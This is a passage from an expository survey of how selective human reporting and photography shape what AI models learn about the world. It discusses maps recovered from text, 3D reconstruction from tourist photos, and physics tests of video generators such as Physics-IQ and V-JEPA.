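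The time of year is a latent variable, meaning that the table does not record it directly but it affects many of the entries. Deleting the scores between the months changes only 144 of the table's 625 million entries. Karkada and colleagues proved that the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, so a deletion of fixed size matters less as the number of seasonal words increases. As a check, they used a small table of only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, and the months again formed a circle. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months lost their order.

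The result matters for reporting bias because it means that a fact can be recovered from text even if nobody states it, as long as it affects enough of what people do write. It also helps to explain an earlier failure in *Reconstructing Maps from Text* (Avery, Goldstone and Jones, 2020), which invented maps of 20 cities and generated short statements about every pair, such as "A is north of B" or "A is far from B". Four standard embedding methods recovered the map in 23 of 24 tests when statements about nearby pairs were more common, but in only 2 of 24 when every pair appeared equally often. The artificial text had no words such as "harbour" or "desert" that belong to some places more than others, so no other pattern of word use could make up for the equal counts.

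But the statements contained a great deal of geography. Every "A is north of B" came with a "B is south of A", so a method that ignores word order finds both directions equally often beside each city. Avery and colleagues also tried a model that stores each statement separately and compares cities by how each relates to a third one. It recovered the maps even when every pair was equally common, so the standard methods had failed because of how they learned.

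### Famous places and neglected ones

Writers name some cities far more often than others of the same size. In Louwerse and Zwaan's sample of the *New York Times*, Seattle appears 304 times and El Paso 14 times, although each had about 515,000 inhabitants. The formula for translation symmetry accounts for this by including the frequency of each word, so fame alone should not move Seattle's estimated position closer to or further from its neighbours. But chance has a much larger effect on an estimate from 14 mentions, so El Paso's position is less certain.

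The newspaper maps are consistent with this account. In all three newspapers, the most frequently named cities matched the real map better than the least frequently named ones. In the *New York Times*, the scores were 0.59 and 0.24 respectively. Group size may explain part of the difference, because a map of seven cities is easier to fit than one of 33.

More coverage of a region did not always produce more accurate positions. Estimates from the *Los Angeles Times* were less accurate for western cities than estimates from the two New York papers, while the New York papers gave less accurate estimates for the Northeast and Midwest. Perhaps a local paper names nearby cities for so many reasons that distance matters less, or it leaves out local geography that its readers already know. Louwerse and Zwaan did not test these explanations.

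Interest in particular combinations causes more systematic distortion, as it did with the photographed dogs and beetles. Karkada and colleagues recovered a timeline from Wikipedia that has visible kinks at the years of the two world wars. So many articles discuss the wars that those years appear together more often than expected from the time between them.

Fame also affects which places researchers use to test language models. Gurnee and Tegmark dropped places whose English Wikipedia articles had fewer than 5,000 views over three years, so their R² of 0.91 applies to places that many English readers look up. They say scores were low in New York City mainly because most of its schools, bridges and churches are obscure. Scale must contribute too, since distinguishing two boroughs takes much more precise information than distinguishing two continents. McKenzie, Janowicz and Kessler (2025),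 in *Trust in foundation models and GenAI*, add that gazetteers (directories of place names) are more complete and accurate for Western countries. The places most likely to be missing from a model's training text are therefore also likely to be missing from the test.

*Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025) found large regional differences in how well language models recover travel routes. They did consistently worse in Africa, the Middle East, Oceania, South America and South Asia than in Europe, North America and Southeast Asia. For Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen, the gap between Africa and North America was as large as 50%. GPT-4.1, however, did unusually well in South Asia, mostly on hiking trails in Bhutan. The study attributes the regional differences to training data that concentrate on the West. That is probably a large part of the cause, but models also did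 better on driving, bus and cycling routes, which follow well-defined roads. If the African routes included fewer of these, the type of route would account for some of the gap.

Evidence on wealth is less direct. The same study cites a 2024 finding by Manvi and colleagues that language models favour places with higher socioeconomic status, but this doesn't show that the models locate those places more accurately. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) notes that models that process images are less accurate on pictures from lower-income regions. It also reports that location encoders, which turn coordinates into embeddings for other models, increase both accuracy and geographic bias. Higher average accuracy may therefore come mainly from places that models already handled well.

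A model can also have the right local information and still treat one country as the default. *Location Not Found* (2026) examined answers to questions in several languages whose speakers live in different countries. In an average of 17.5% of responses, models gave the correct local answer but added American norms that nobody had asked about. They made an explicit comparison with the United States in only 1.4%. Because the models already had the correct local information when they added American norms, more text about the neglected countries might not fix the problem.

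### Predicting text and understanding it

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in interviews in 2023 that a model can predict text well only if it captures something of the reality that produced the text. He gave the example of a detective novel that stops just before the detective names the culprit. To predict the name, a reader has to work out who did it. By the same reasoning, information about where cities are would help a model continue the sentence "We drove north from Portland and stopped for the night in".

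The recovered maps support this argument less than they seem to. Gurnee and Tegmark contrast the hypothesis that language models learn a huge collection of correlations with the hypothesis that they learn a compact model of the process behind the data. For geography, the two can be the same. The simplest models in Karkada and colleagues' study only compress a table of word pairs, and they also produce a map, although they could never solve the detective novel in Sutskever's example. A map inside a language model is therefore real information about the world, but it is not evidence that the model can do that kind of reasoning.

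The physical world also affects text only through the people who write it. A model that predicts the *New York Times* well has to reproduce how often the paper mentions each city, including 304 mentions of Seattle and 14 of El Paso, and training rewards it for this as much as for getting geography right. Two cities may appear together because they are close or because their companies trade with each other, and even a model that predicts the text perfectly may be unable to tell which.

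Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, which they define as the relation between words and what speakers use them to communicate. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns to predict the replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the people. The octopus can manage small talk, but when a bear attacks the other person and they ask how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it cannot help because it does not know what bears or sticks are.

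The octopus could probably draw a map of the islands using Louwerse and Zwaan's method if the two people often mentioned the spring together with the cliff, and the beach together with the boat. But it would not know that the words on its map named places. Ramidi and Scharp call the information in embeddings relational in this sense, because a word's numbers are informative only in relation to the numbers for other words. The recovered maps are therefore compatible with Bender and Koller's conclusion about meaning.

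Bender and Koller's prediction about performance has held up less well. They gave the bear message to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and its replies were useless. Current models give sensible advice, since people have written a lot about bears and sticks on the web, whereas the octopus had only two people's messages. Current models often train on images too, and Bender and Koller accept that linking words to things outside language could supply some meaning.

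Someone who thinks text is enough can also reply that relations greatly limit what the words could refer to. Few ways of assigning 50 city names to points on the Earth would match all the distances between the real cities, so a handful of outside facts could determine which one is correct. This is a good reply for geography, but it still requires those facts, and it works only where the text contains enough relations to make the assignment nearly unique.

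Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun (2022), in *AI and the Limits of Language*, object that text covers too little, because much human knowledge is practical or perceptual and people who share it do not need to put it into words. They conclude that a system trained on language alone will never come close to human intelligence. Cities are an unusually favourable case for text, because writers constantly name places and geography affects much of what they write. Very few words depend on how tightly to grip a wet glass. If hardly any other words vary with an unstated fact, that fact will not be preserved in the way the circle of months was.

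Gurnee and Tegmark call coordinates in space and time basic ingredients of a world model, and do not claim that their map is a full one. They suspect, but have not shown, that language models build more on top of these coordinates. They have some evidence that Llama-2 uses what their probes found. When they fixed the activity of one date-tracking neuron at different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a famous song, film and book appeared. But this test involved only one neuron and three works, and it concerned dates, not places.

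## Buildings reconstructed from tourist photographs

Newspapers yielded only rough maps, because they mention two cities together for many reasons besides distance. By contrast, a window's position in a photograph depends only on where the window and the camera are, which way the camera points and how its lens forms the image. Researchers can therefore compute the shape of a building from holiday pictures, even though tourists favour a few buildings and photograph them from a few spots. Agarwal, Snavely and colleagues (2009) reported in *Building Rome in a Day* that Flickr had over 50,000 photographs of the Trevi Fountain.

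### Structure from motion

The standard method, structure from motion, works out the shape of a scene from how its appearance changes as the camera moves. Here, the changes in viewpoint come from tourists standing in different places. *Photo Tourism* (Snavely, Seitz and Szeliski, 2006) presents its system as the first to succeed with the kind of pictures found on Google and Flickr, taken with hundreds of different cameras in all kinds of weather and in every season.

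Their program first finds distinctive spots in each picture, such as the corner of a window. A typical picture has several thousand. The program describes each spot by the pattern of light and dark around it, then compares the pictures two at a time and matches spots with similar descriptions.

Many matches are wrong because one window looks much like another. A point in the first picture can appear in the second only along a certain line, which depends on the cameras' relative positions and directions, and the program uses this to find the bad matches. It repeatedly picks a few matches at random, calculates the camera arrangement they imply, and checks how many other matches fit it. It keeps the arrangement that fits the most matches and discards the matches that don't fit. If fewer than 20 are left, it treats the pictures as unrelated. It then links the remaining matches across pictures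 into tracks, each of which should follow one point on the building. A track that includes two spots in the same picture must contain a mistake, so the program drops it.

The next step solves for the cameras and the points together. Each camera has seven unknowns (three for its position, three for its direction and one for its focal length, or zoom), and each point has three. Every sighting of a point supplies two numbers, its horizontal and vertical position in the picture. Two pictures that share 100 points therefore provide 400 numbers for 314 unknowns. The program looks for the values that minimise the total reprojection error,

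E = Σ ‖ qᵢⱼ − P(cameraᵢ, pointⱼ) ‖

where qᵢⱼ is the place where point j appears in picture i, and P gives the place where it should appear if the current estimates are right. The program begins with two pictures that have many matches but come from well-separated positions, and adds the other cameras gradually. After each round it removes tracks that fit badly and solves again.

### A triangulation with numbers

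Once the cameras' positions and directions are known, the calculation finds each point by triangulation. Suppose two tourists stand 10 metres apart in front of a cathedral, with their cameras level and pointing in the same direction. Both cameras have a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A stone head on the façade appears 200 pixels right of centre in the left tourist's picture and 300 pixels left of centre in the right tourist's. In both, it is 300 pixels above centre.

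If the head is X metres to the right of the left camera, Y metres above it and Z metres in front of it, then

- Left picture: 1,000 · X / Z = 200
- Right picture: 1,000 · (X − 10) / Z = −300

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 10,000 / Z = 500, so the façade is 20 metres away. X is therefore 4 metres, and the height in the picture gives Y = 300 · 20 / 1,000 = 6 metres.

The calculation needed the vertical position from only one picture, so the vertical position in the other can be used to check the match. If the supposed match in the right picture were 340 pixels above the centre, the two lines of sight would never meet, so the match would have to be false. A false match at the correct height would pass this test and produce a point at the wrong depth, and only a third picture could reveal the error.

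The distance estimate is more accurate when the tourists stand farther apart. If they are 10 metres apart, an error of one pixel changes the estimated distance to the façade from 20 metres to 20.04. If they are only 10 centimetres apart, the head shifts by just 5 pixels between the pictures, and the same error could change the estimate from 20 metres to 25. A thousand photographs from one popular spot are therefore less useful than a few from different sides of the square.

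### Cathedrals and whole cities

Snavely and colleagues applied the method to photographs from Flickr searches. Three years later, Agarwal and colleagues used 62 computers to try to reconstruct whole cities.

| Subject | Year | Photographs processed | Photographs placed in a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notre-Dame, Paris | 2006 | 2,635 | 597 |
| Half Dome, Yosemite | 2006 | 1,882 | 325 |
| Trevi Fountain, Rome | 2006 | 466 | 360 |
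| Trafalgar Square, London | 2006 | 1,893 | 278 |
| Dubrovnik | 2009 | 57,845 | 11,868 |
| Rome | 2009 | 150,000 | 36,658 |
| Venice | 2009 | 250,000 | 47,925 |

Reconstructing Notre-Dame from tourist photographs took about two weeks in 2006. Reconstructing Rome took 21 hours in 2009. The largest single model, of St Mark's Square in Venice, was built from 13,699 photographs and contains 4.5 million points.

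When projected back onto the photographs, points in the *Photo Tourism* models landed an average of 1.5 pixels from the features they represented, in pictures of about 1,600 by 1,100 pixels. At the distance in the cathedral example, that is about 3 centimetres. This error measures how closely a model matches the photographs, not how closely it matches a survey of the building. Snavely and colleagues note that small errors can accumulate across a large model and gradually bend it, even though each part looks right beside its neighbours.

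### Why popularity does not distort the shape

People choose which buildings to photograph, from where, in what light and in which season, but these choices do not change the projection equation. Given the positions of the camera and the stone head, the head appears at the same place in the picture whoever took it. As with the beetles indoors, the selection cancels because it affects how often each combination of camera and building occurs, but not what the picture looks like given that combination.

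If 1,000 people take photographs from the cathedral steps and ten from the side street, the view from the steps contributes 100 times as many terms to the total error. This makes no difference if the measurements are perfect, because the true shape reduces every term to zero. When they are imperfect, the model is more precise in the parts photographed most often, but it isn't distorted towards them. In one test, Snavely and colleagues added Ansel Adams's 1960 photograph of the moon over Half Dome to their model. Although Adams had chosen the view for its beauty, they could use the same equation to calculate where he had stood.

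Agarwal and colleagues used the redundancy. For the largest model in Rome, the Colosseum, their program selected 254 of 2,106 connected photographs, computed the shape from those and then added nearly all the others.

The argument only works if the matched points belong to something that stays still, and the photographer's choice of subject can break this condition. Li, Xiangli and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Tail Internet Photo Reconstruction*, inspected 2,474 scenes from an earlier project that had placed more than 100 photographs in each. They rejected 609 scenes, about a quarter, because of moving contents or faulty geometry. In some of the rejected scenes, the program had matched people or aircraft instead of the surroundings. Someone who photographs a parade puts the crowd in the middle of the frame, so most of the matches may come from objects that move.

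### What the photographs leave open

Ordinary photographs do not reveal scale. If the two tourists stood 20 metres apart and the cathedral were twice as large and twice as far away, every pixel position in the example would be the same. More photographs would not help, because the scene and the distances between the cameras can always be enlarged together. One known length, such as the width of a door, is enough to set the scale. Snavely and colleagues had a user move, turn and resize each model until it fitted a map.

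Agarwal and colleagues point out that their pictures show what people find worth photographing. The models therefore include popular interiors, such as the Hall of Maps (230,182 points), but lack surfaces that nobody photographed. Rome and Venice were reconstructed mainly as separate landmarks, while one model of Dubrovnik covered the entire old city.

The same selection determines which sites get a 3D model at all. Li and colleagues counted 6,985 scenes with more than 50 placed photographs and 418,056 with fewer. By that standard, fewer than 2% of sites have good coverage, even among those with photographs in a large public collection. COLMAP, a widely used structure-from-motion program, could not place any photographs of the Calvaire de Plougonven, a carved stone monument in Brittany.

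Look-alike façades are a different problem, because the photographs often show enough detail to tell them apart. The four sides of Big Ben are so similar that programs mistake one for another and merge them. *Doppelgangers* (Cai, Tung and colleagues, 2023) collected 16 scenes with repeated or symmetrical structures, and plain COLMAP reconstructed all of them incorrectly. Some reconstructions had extra towers and domes, while others merged different sides of a building into one.

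Sides of a building that look alike still differ in their individual bricks, sculptures and backgrounds. Cai and colleagues trained a network to decide whether two similar pictures show the same surface. Volunteers at Wikimedia Commons had already sorted many photographs into categories such as "North facade", which supplied the correct answers for training. When the network filtered the matches, the reconstruction program COLMAP built 12 of the 16 scenes correctly with the same setting throughout. The earlier failures therefore came mainly from the matching method, although the selection of photographs sometimes contributed. If nobody photographs the corners that connect the front of a building to its back, a program that avoids false matches can only produce two separate models.

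### Models that predict shape directly

Structure from motion relies on the laws of perspective and assumes almost nothing about buildings. Since about 2018, researchers have also trained networks to predict shape, often using results from structure from motion as the correct answers. MegaDepth, an early dataset of this kind, used reconstructed landmarks to teach networks to estimate depth from a single photograph. Li and colleagues removed people, cars and other passing objects from its depth maps.

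A single photograph does not determine depth, since a small model nearby can look exactly like a large building far away. A network has to rely on regularities, such as the usual height of a door. It learns these from scenes that people photographed and that a program could reconstruct.

*FastVGGT* (2025) traces the later development of reconstruction methods from DUSt3R, which predicts a 3D position for every pixel in two photographs without camera information. In *VGGT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to handle one to hundreds of pictures. Their network estimates camera parameters, depths and 3D points in under a second, and they report better results than methods that refine their estimates step by step.

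Larger models and more training data have since brought large gains. In *VGGT-Ω*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 10 billion parameters. When they increased the number of training sequences from about 2,000 to 2 million, the average error in the position of points fell from 0.275 to 0.073 for a model with 1 billion parameters. On ETH3D, a standard test of static scenes, VGGT scored 18.8 out of 100 and the largest new model scored 56.3. The score reflects how many pairs of cameras a model places to within 3 degrees.

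The training data went through another round of selection, this time by machines. Wang and colleagues started with about 40 million Internet-style videos. They used a vision-language model to remove half of the clips as too difficult to reconstruct and another 40% as likely to give poor accuracy, for instance because the camera hardly moved or the surfaces were repetitive. Further checks left about 800,000 sequences, or 2% of the original number. These labelled videos therefore favour scenes that existing methods already handle well. They also added artificial scenes with more extreme motion, and unlabelled videos that had not gone through the strictest checks.

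### Where coverage ends

VGGT and its successors predict depth only for the pixels they receive, so if no photograph shows the back of a building, they leave it empty, as structure from motion does. But they can connect pictures that overlap little or not at all. In *Emergent Extreme-View Geometry in 3D Foundation Models*, Zhang, Tung and colleagues (2025) gave VGGT pairs of Internet photographs with no overlap, from scenes not in its training data. For nearly half the pairs, it estimated the camera's rotation between the two photographs to within 30 degrees. A random guess at the compass direction would be that close one time in six, even if the tilt were already correct.

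Zhang and colleagues looked at which parts of the second picture most influenced how the network processed a spot in the first. When the second picture did not show that spot, the network relied on the edge nearest to where the spot would be, or on matching ornament and curves elsewhere on the building. They then adjusted about 80,000 of the network's more than 1 billion parameters using 65,000 pairs of pictures. This reduced the median error from 42.4 to 13.1 degrees on pairs taken from clearly different positions. Such a small adjustment probably made better use of what the network already contained rather than teaching it architecture from scratch.

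These estimates are still informed guesses, because two photographs without overlap are compatible with many buildings, and the network produces one that resembles those in its training data. It will do well on a symmetrical gate and badly on one whose left half burned down and was rebuilt in another style. *PoseCrafter* (2025) also found that the older DUSt3R consistently beat VGGT on pairs of landmark photographs with little or no overlap, although VGGT is larger and has better average scores.

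Li and colleagues found that learned models often fail on less photographed sites, because their training pictures are mostly dense, evenly spaced and clean. To fix this, they took well-photographed landmarks, kept only a scattered subset of the pictures, and trained models to recover from that subset the shape reconstructed from the full set. Models trained this way became more reliable on sparse collections. The method makes the training pictures sparse, but the buildings are still famous ones. If wayside monuments differ in shape from cathedrals, this training will correct only part of the problem.

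Unusual camera angles also cause errors. When a drone rolled sideways while flying towards a tower, Depth Anything 3, a competitor of VGGT, produced several copies of the tower in its reconstruction. People usually hold a camera upright, so photographer bias may partly explain this. VGGT-Ω handled the same sequence correctly, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its more varied training data. However, they chose the example themselves, and one sequence is weak evidence of how often either model fails.

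Other systems generate pictures of a scene from new positions, inventing whatever the original photographs don't show. A convincing picture of the back of a cathedral is therefore weak evidence of what is there. *VGGT-Diff* (2026) compares several such systems on scenes with six source photographs, and reports that methods competing with its own blurred thin structures, distorted shapes or drifted away from the requested viewpoint.

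### Three-dimensional structure in general image models

VGGT learned from examples that included the correct shape. Most image models learn from separate pictures, without depths or camera positions, and researchers have used probes to find out how much spatial structure they acquire anyway. *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (2024) tested how well models represent the depth and orientation of the surfaces visible in one picture. Most did this well, except for vision-language models. It also tested whether models represent the same part of an object in the same way from different viewpoints. They did so inconsistently, which suggests that they had learned how things look from particular angles rather than a single shape that accounts for all the views.

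Cai and colleagues found a similar result with look-alike buildings. They trained a classifier on features from DINO to tell whether two pictures showed the same surface. Its average precision was 62% to 63%, where guessing gives about 50%. Their own network reached 95%, but only because it also received a map of the matching spots in the two pictures. In a comparison with a smaller training set, removing these maps reduced its average precision from 93.6% to 64.7%.

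DINO's training is a likely explanation. The model learns by matching crops of one picture, which never requires it to work out that two tourists photographed opposite sides of the same tower. Treating a cathedral's north and south fronts as the same even helps a model recognise the cathedral. The photographs contain the information needed to tell the two fronts apart, but the training does not reward a model for using it.

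Researchers disagree about how to measure this kind of knowledge. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025) argues that depth and consistency between views are not always the best measures, and probes video models directly for three-dimensional properties. A model may also score low on consistency because it stores shape in a form that simply comparing features cannot detect. The general models are a good starting point for further training. VGGT-Ω began as DINOv3, a later member of the DINO family, and learned to place cameras and surfaces in a common space by training further on known geometry.

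## Internet video and the laws of motion

Structure from motion works on a cathedral because the cathedral doesn't move. Video also records how things move, so a model trained on millions of videos might learn why a thrown ball comes down. In 2024, OpenAI presented its video generator Sora as a step towards a general simulator of the physical world. But people film what they think is worth watching, then edit it. What a model can learn about motion depends on what this selection removes and how it learns from the rest.

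### What people film and keep

Researchers can't measure this selection directly, because nobody has counted all the things that fall, roll and spill in the world. The contents of popular training collections give some indication. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) describes three of them. Kinetics 710 has about 650,000 clips, each about ten seconds long, of 710 activities such as kayaking and ironing. HowTo100M has about 1.2 million tutorials, which would take 15 years to watch. Something-Something v2 has about 200,000 clips of single motions, such as throwing or uncovering an object. The videos in all three usually show a person doing something on purpose.

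Video generators reproduce some patterns in such footage. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) gave the open generator Wan 2.2 a picture of a rubber duck standing still on a table. In the resulting video, a hand appeared and touched the duck. No hand appeared when the prompt added that the scene contained only the described objects and actions. Hardly anyone posts a video of a motionless duck, so a hand is a reasonable guess about how an Internet video would continue, even though a rubber duck left alone on a table would stay still.

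*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) reports similar cases. When Google's Lumiere continued a clip of balls on a red pool table, the table immediately turned green. Sora often cut to a different shot, as a film editor would, although the prompt asked for a fixed camera. These are only examples, and the developers' later tuning may have contributed to them.

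People also delete failed attempts. Suppose basketball players try 1,000 shots from the halfway line and 20 go in. If they post half the hits and 1% of the misses, the web gets 10 hits and about 10 misses. A model trained on these videos will give a shot about a 50% chance of going in as the ball leaves the player's hands, when the true figure is 2%.

Yet the ball follows the same kind of arc in all of those videos. Let x be everything that determines its flight (position, velocity, spin and the movement of the air) and y the path it takes. For any x, one path has a probability of 1 and every other path has a probability of 0. Selection multiplies each probability by some factor, but rescaling them to add up to 1 gives 1 and 0 again, as long as people keep some of the videos with that x. Even selection by outcome therefore leaves a deterministic law unchanged. It does change the odds of a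 hit, because a viewer can't see the speed and spin precisely enough to tell which path the ball will take.

Other quantities are missing from the footage altogether. A dropped ball falls a distance of ½gt² in t seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If an editor plays the clip at half speed, the fall takes twice as long, and anyone who trusts the clip's timing will calculate a quarter of the true g. Free fall does not reveal mass either, because heavy and light balls fall alike when air resistance is negligible. A collision reveals a little more, since the total momentum stays the same:

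m₁ · (v₁ − v₁′) = m₂ · (v₂′ − v₂)

where v is a ball's speed before the collision and v′ its speed afterwards. If one ball slows from 3 to 1 metres per second and the ball it hits speeds up from 0 to 4, the first ball is twice as heavy as the second. The video can't show whether they weigh 200 and 100 grams or 2 kilograms and 1 kilogram.

### Filmed experiments

Motamed and colleagues built a test called Physics-IQ from 66 experiments they filmed. In one, a rubber duck interrupts a row of falling dominoes, and in another, a kettlebell drops onto a pillow. Three fixed cameras recorded each experiment twice, which gave 396 eight-second videos. A model receives the first three seconds, or only the last frame of those if it accepts just one image, and generates the next five. Most models also receive a written description that does not reveal the outcome. This matters because, as *A Mechanistic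 View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out, an apple in a generated video may fall only because the prompt described it falling.

Three of the four measures compare the parts of the picture that move in the real and generated videos. One compares where movement occurs, another where and when, and the third where and how much. The simplest divides the area that moves in both videos by the area that moves in either. If 100 pixels move in each video and 60 of them are the same, the overlap is 60/140, or 43%.

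Dominoes never fall in exactly the same way twice, so the program divides each overlap by the overlap between the two real takes. It then averages the results and subtracts a penalty for differences in pixel values:

score = average of (overlap of generated and real video / overlap of two real takes) − extra pixel error

A second real take would score 100. The best of the eight model versions scored 29.5.

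| Model | Input | Physics-IQ score | How often Gemini 1.5 Pro spotted the generated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoPoet | Several frames | 29.5 | 77.3% |
| Lumiere | Several frames | 23.0 | 86.9% |
| Runway Gen 3 | One image | 22.8 | 74.8% |
| Sora | One image | 10.0 | 55.6% |

The last column measures realism. Gemini, a vision-language model, saw a real and a generated video of the same experiment and had to pick the generated one, so 50% means it could not tell them apart. Sora's videos looked the most real and had the lowest physics score. Runway's video of someone lowering a burning match into a glass of water had a similar mismatch. Each frame looked fine, but the sequence was impossible because a candle appeared as the flame touched the water, and the match lit it.

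Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physical understanding across eight model versions. Eight is too few to establish their conclusion that the two are unrelated. A correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 in either direction to be significant, so they could have missed a fairly strong relationship. They acknowledge that Sora's cuts between shots also lowered its score. Their examples do show that a video can look real and break the laws of physics.

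The test can also penalise a physically possible video, since it treats one recorded outcome as the right answer. Models that received several frames had an advantage, because a single image does not show how fast a ball is rolling. VideoPoet scored 20.3 when it received only one frame.

### Newer generators

Rädsch and colleagues audited the 198 Physics-IQ videos that serve as test items. They found unclear prompts for 69 of them and irrelevant movement in 59. For example, one prompt mentioned a tennis ball rolling towards a rubber duck but didn't indicate the ball's speed. They rewrote the prompts, removed the irrelevant movement and changed the scoring so that every video counts equally. They then tested six newer generators, starting each generated video from a single image.

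| Generator | Original test | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |

The best single-image score on the original test thus rose from 22.8 to 35.4 between the two studies. Sora 2's results are a reason to interpret such scores cautiously. With the original prompts, the model scored 42.8 in October 2025 and 12.7 in April 2026, and its later videos contained a lot of unwanted camera movement. It is very unlikely to have lost most of its ability to depict physics in six months, so the score must depend heavily on how well a model follows instructions.

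The highest score that Rädsch and colleagues report on the original test is 62.6. The method behind it uses a second model, which predicts how scenes continue, to guide a generator while it produces a video. The generator improved without new footage of falling objects, so part of the earlier failure came from how generators use what they have learned.

Other tests from 2026 still find frequent errors. For *Physion-Eval* (2026), experts examined videos of events in which physics matters, made by five leading generators. They found at least one physical error in 83.3% of the videos with an outside viewpoint and 93.5% of those shown as if through a participant's eyes. Selection may explain the difference if people post fewer first-person videos, but such videos also show hands and objects in close contact, which is hard to generate from any viewpoint. Because a single error was enough for a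 video to count, most of what happened in the videos could still have been correct.

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) measures positions and angles in generated videos and checks whether they satisfy the relevant physical relationship, without needing a reference video. Across 40 tasks and eight models, it too found a gap between how smoothly a video runs and how well it obeys the physics.

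### Surprise at impossible events

Generating a video requires a model to draw every detail, including many that have nothing to do with motion. Garrido and colleagues tested a model that skips the drawing. V-JEPA, which Meta developed, learns from videos with large blocks hidden. One network turns the video into embeddings, and another predicts the embeddings of the hidden part from those of the visible part. Training reduces

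error = | predicted embedding − actual embedding |

The model can ignore the exact pattern of leaves on a tree if it helps to predict nothing else.

To test for knowledge of physics, Garrido and colleagues borrowed a method from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events that should be impossible. They showed V-JEPA pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, that differed in one respect, such as whether a ball that rolled behind a screen came out again. The model predicted the embeddings of upcoming frames, and they used its prediction error as a measure of surprise. The model got a pair right if its error was higher for the impossible video. V-JEPA was right on 98% of pairs in one test, 66% in another and 62% in a third, where guessing gives 50%. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks, as did two vision-language models.

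The results varied by type of event. These figures come from versions trained only on the HowTo100M tutorials:

| Principle | Test | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported objects fall | GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Objects move along continuous paths | IntPhys | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| Hidden objects still exist | IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Gravity affects how objects move | GRASP | 74.9% | 55.3% |
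| Moving objects keep moving | GRASP | 62.0% | 54.3% |

The model showed no clear gain on collisions or on the principle that solid objects don't pass through one another. Garrido and colleagues suggest that objects may not collide often enough in the training videos. If so, selection is part of the cause. They also mention the model's low frame rate, since a collision can happen between two frames, and its short memory, since it processes only three or four seconds at a time.

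Models trained on 128 hours of tutorials, a thousandth of the collection, still exceeded 70% on every principle tested in that experiment. A model trained only on Something-Something v2 scored almost at chance. If the clips in Something-Something v2 average four seconds, the dataset contains about 220 hours of footage, so quantity can't explain the difference. Crowd workers filmed those clips on request, while people chose to make and post the tutorials. In this case, models learned more from the footage whose makers had chosen more freely what to film, perhaps because a kitchen contains more varied objects and motion than a staged clip.

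The comparison with VideoMAEv2 does not isolate the effect of predicting embeddings, because the two models also had different training data. For each model and principle, Garrido and colleagues chose the number of past frames that gave the best result, so all the scores are somewhat optimistic. The test detects expectations about objects, which do not amount to laws of motion. For example, a model can detect that a ball has vanished without being able to predict how fast balls fall.

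### Simulated collisions

Two experiments removed human selection by using simulations. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, wrote a program that simulates moving objects in two dimensions. According to *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?*, the page that accompanies the paper, these are plain geometric shapes without textures. They obey laws such as inertia and the conservation of energy, and the program can make an unlimited number of videos. The researchers trained standard video generators on them, varied the amount of data and the size of the models, and tested three kinds of new video:

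| Test videos | Result |
|---|---|
| From the same range of conditions as in training | Perfect generalisation |
| Familiar elements in new combinations | Improved with scale |
| Out of distribution, meaning unlike the training videos | Failure, even at larger scale |

When the models failed, they copied the closest training example instead of applying a rule, which Kang and colleagues call case-based generalisation. Copying can look like perfect knowledge when new cases fall within the range of the training data. Suppose a program sees balls rolling at 100 evenly spaced speeds from 1 to 4 metres per second, and moves any new ball at the nearest speed it has seen. Within that range, its error is never more than about 0.015 metres per second, and with 10,000 examples the maximum error is a hundred times smaller. But the program will slow a ball rolling at 6 metres per second to 4, and more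 examples from the same range will never correct this.

The models matched new cases to similar training examples mainly by colour, followed by size, velocity and shape. If all the balls in training were red and all the squares blue, one would therefore expect a blue ball to behave like a blue square, or even to turn into one. This ranking is poorly suited to mechanics, because an object's motion depends heavily on its velocity and not on its colour.

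Human interest can't have caused these failures, since no person picked the clips. But the researchers did limit the conditions, so conditions outside those limits had zero probability of being selected. The training videos would have been the same in a world where balls faster than those shown suddenly slow down, so the videos alone do not determine what a faster ball will do. A physicist would assume that one law applies at all speeds, but these models did not learn in a way that favours this assumption.

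*ACWM-Phys* (2026) found the same weakness in models that predict how a scene responds to a given action, such as a push. The models did well under familiar conditions and consistently worse under new ones, especially when objects deformed on contact or consisted of many particles. The paper suggests that such models still rely heavily on appearance. Including actions in the training data did not solve the problem, though letting a model choose its own actions might help more.

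### Simulated orbits

Orbits pose a different question, because a model can predict them without knowing about forces. The astronomer Johannes Kepler found in the early 17th century that planets move in ellipses, and predicted their positions from the geometry. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the Sun and each planet,

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

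Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, would go from predicting orbits, as Kepler did, to learning the Newtonian laws that explain them. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting a star, each from a different solar system, and recorded the positions every week or every six months. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position. On new solar systems its R² was above 0.9999, and it could continue orbits accurately for a long time.

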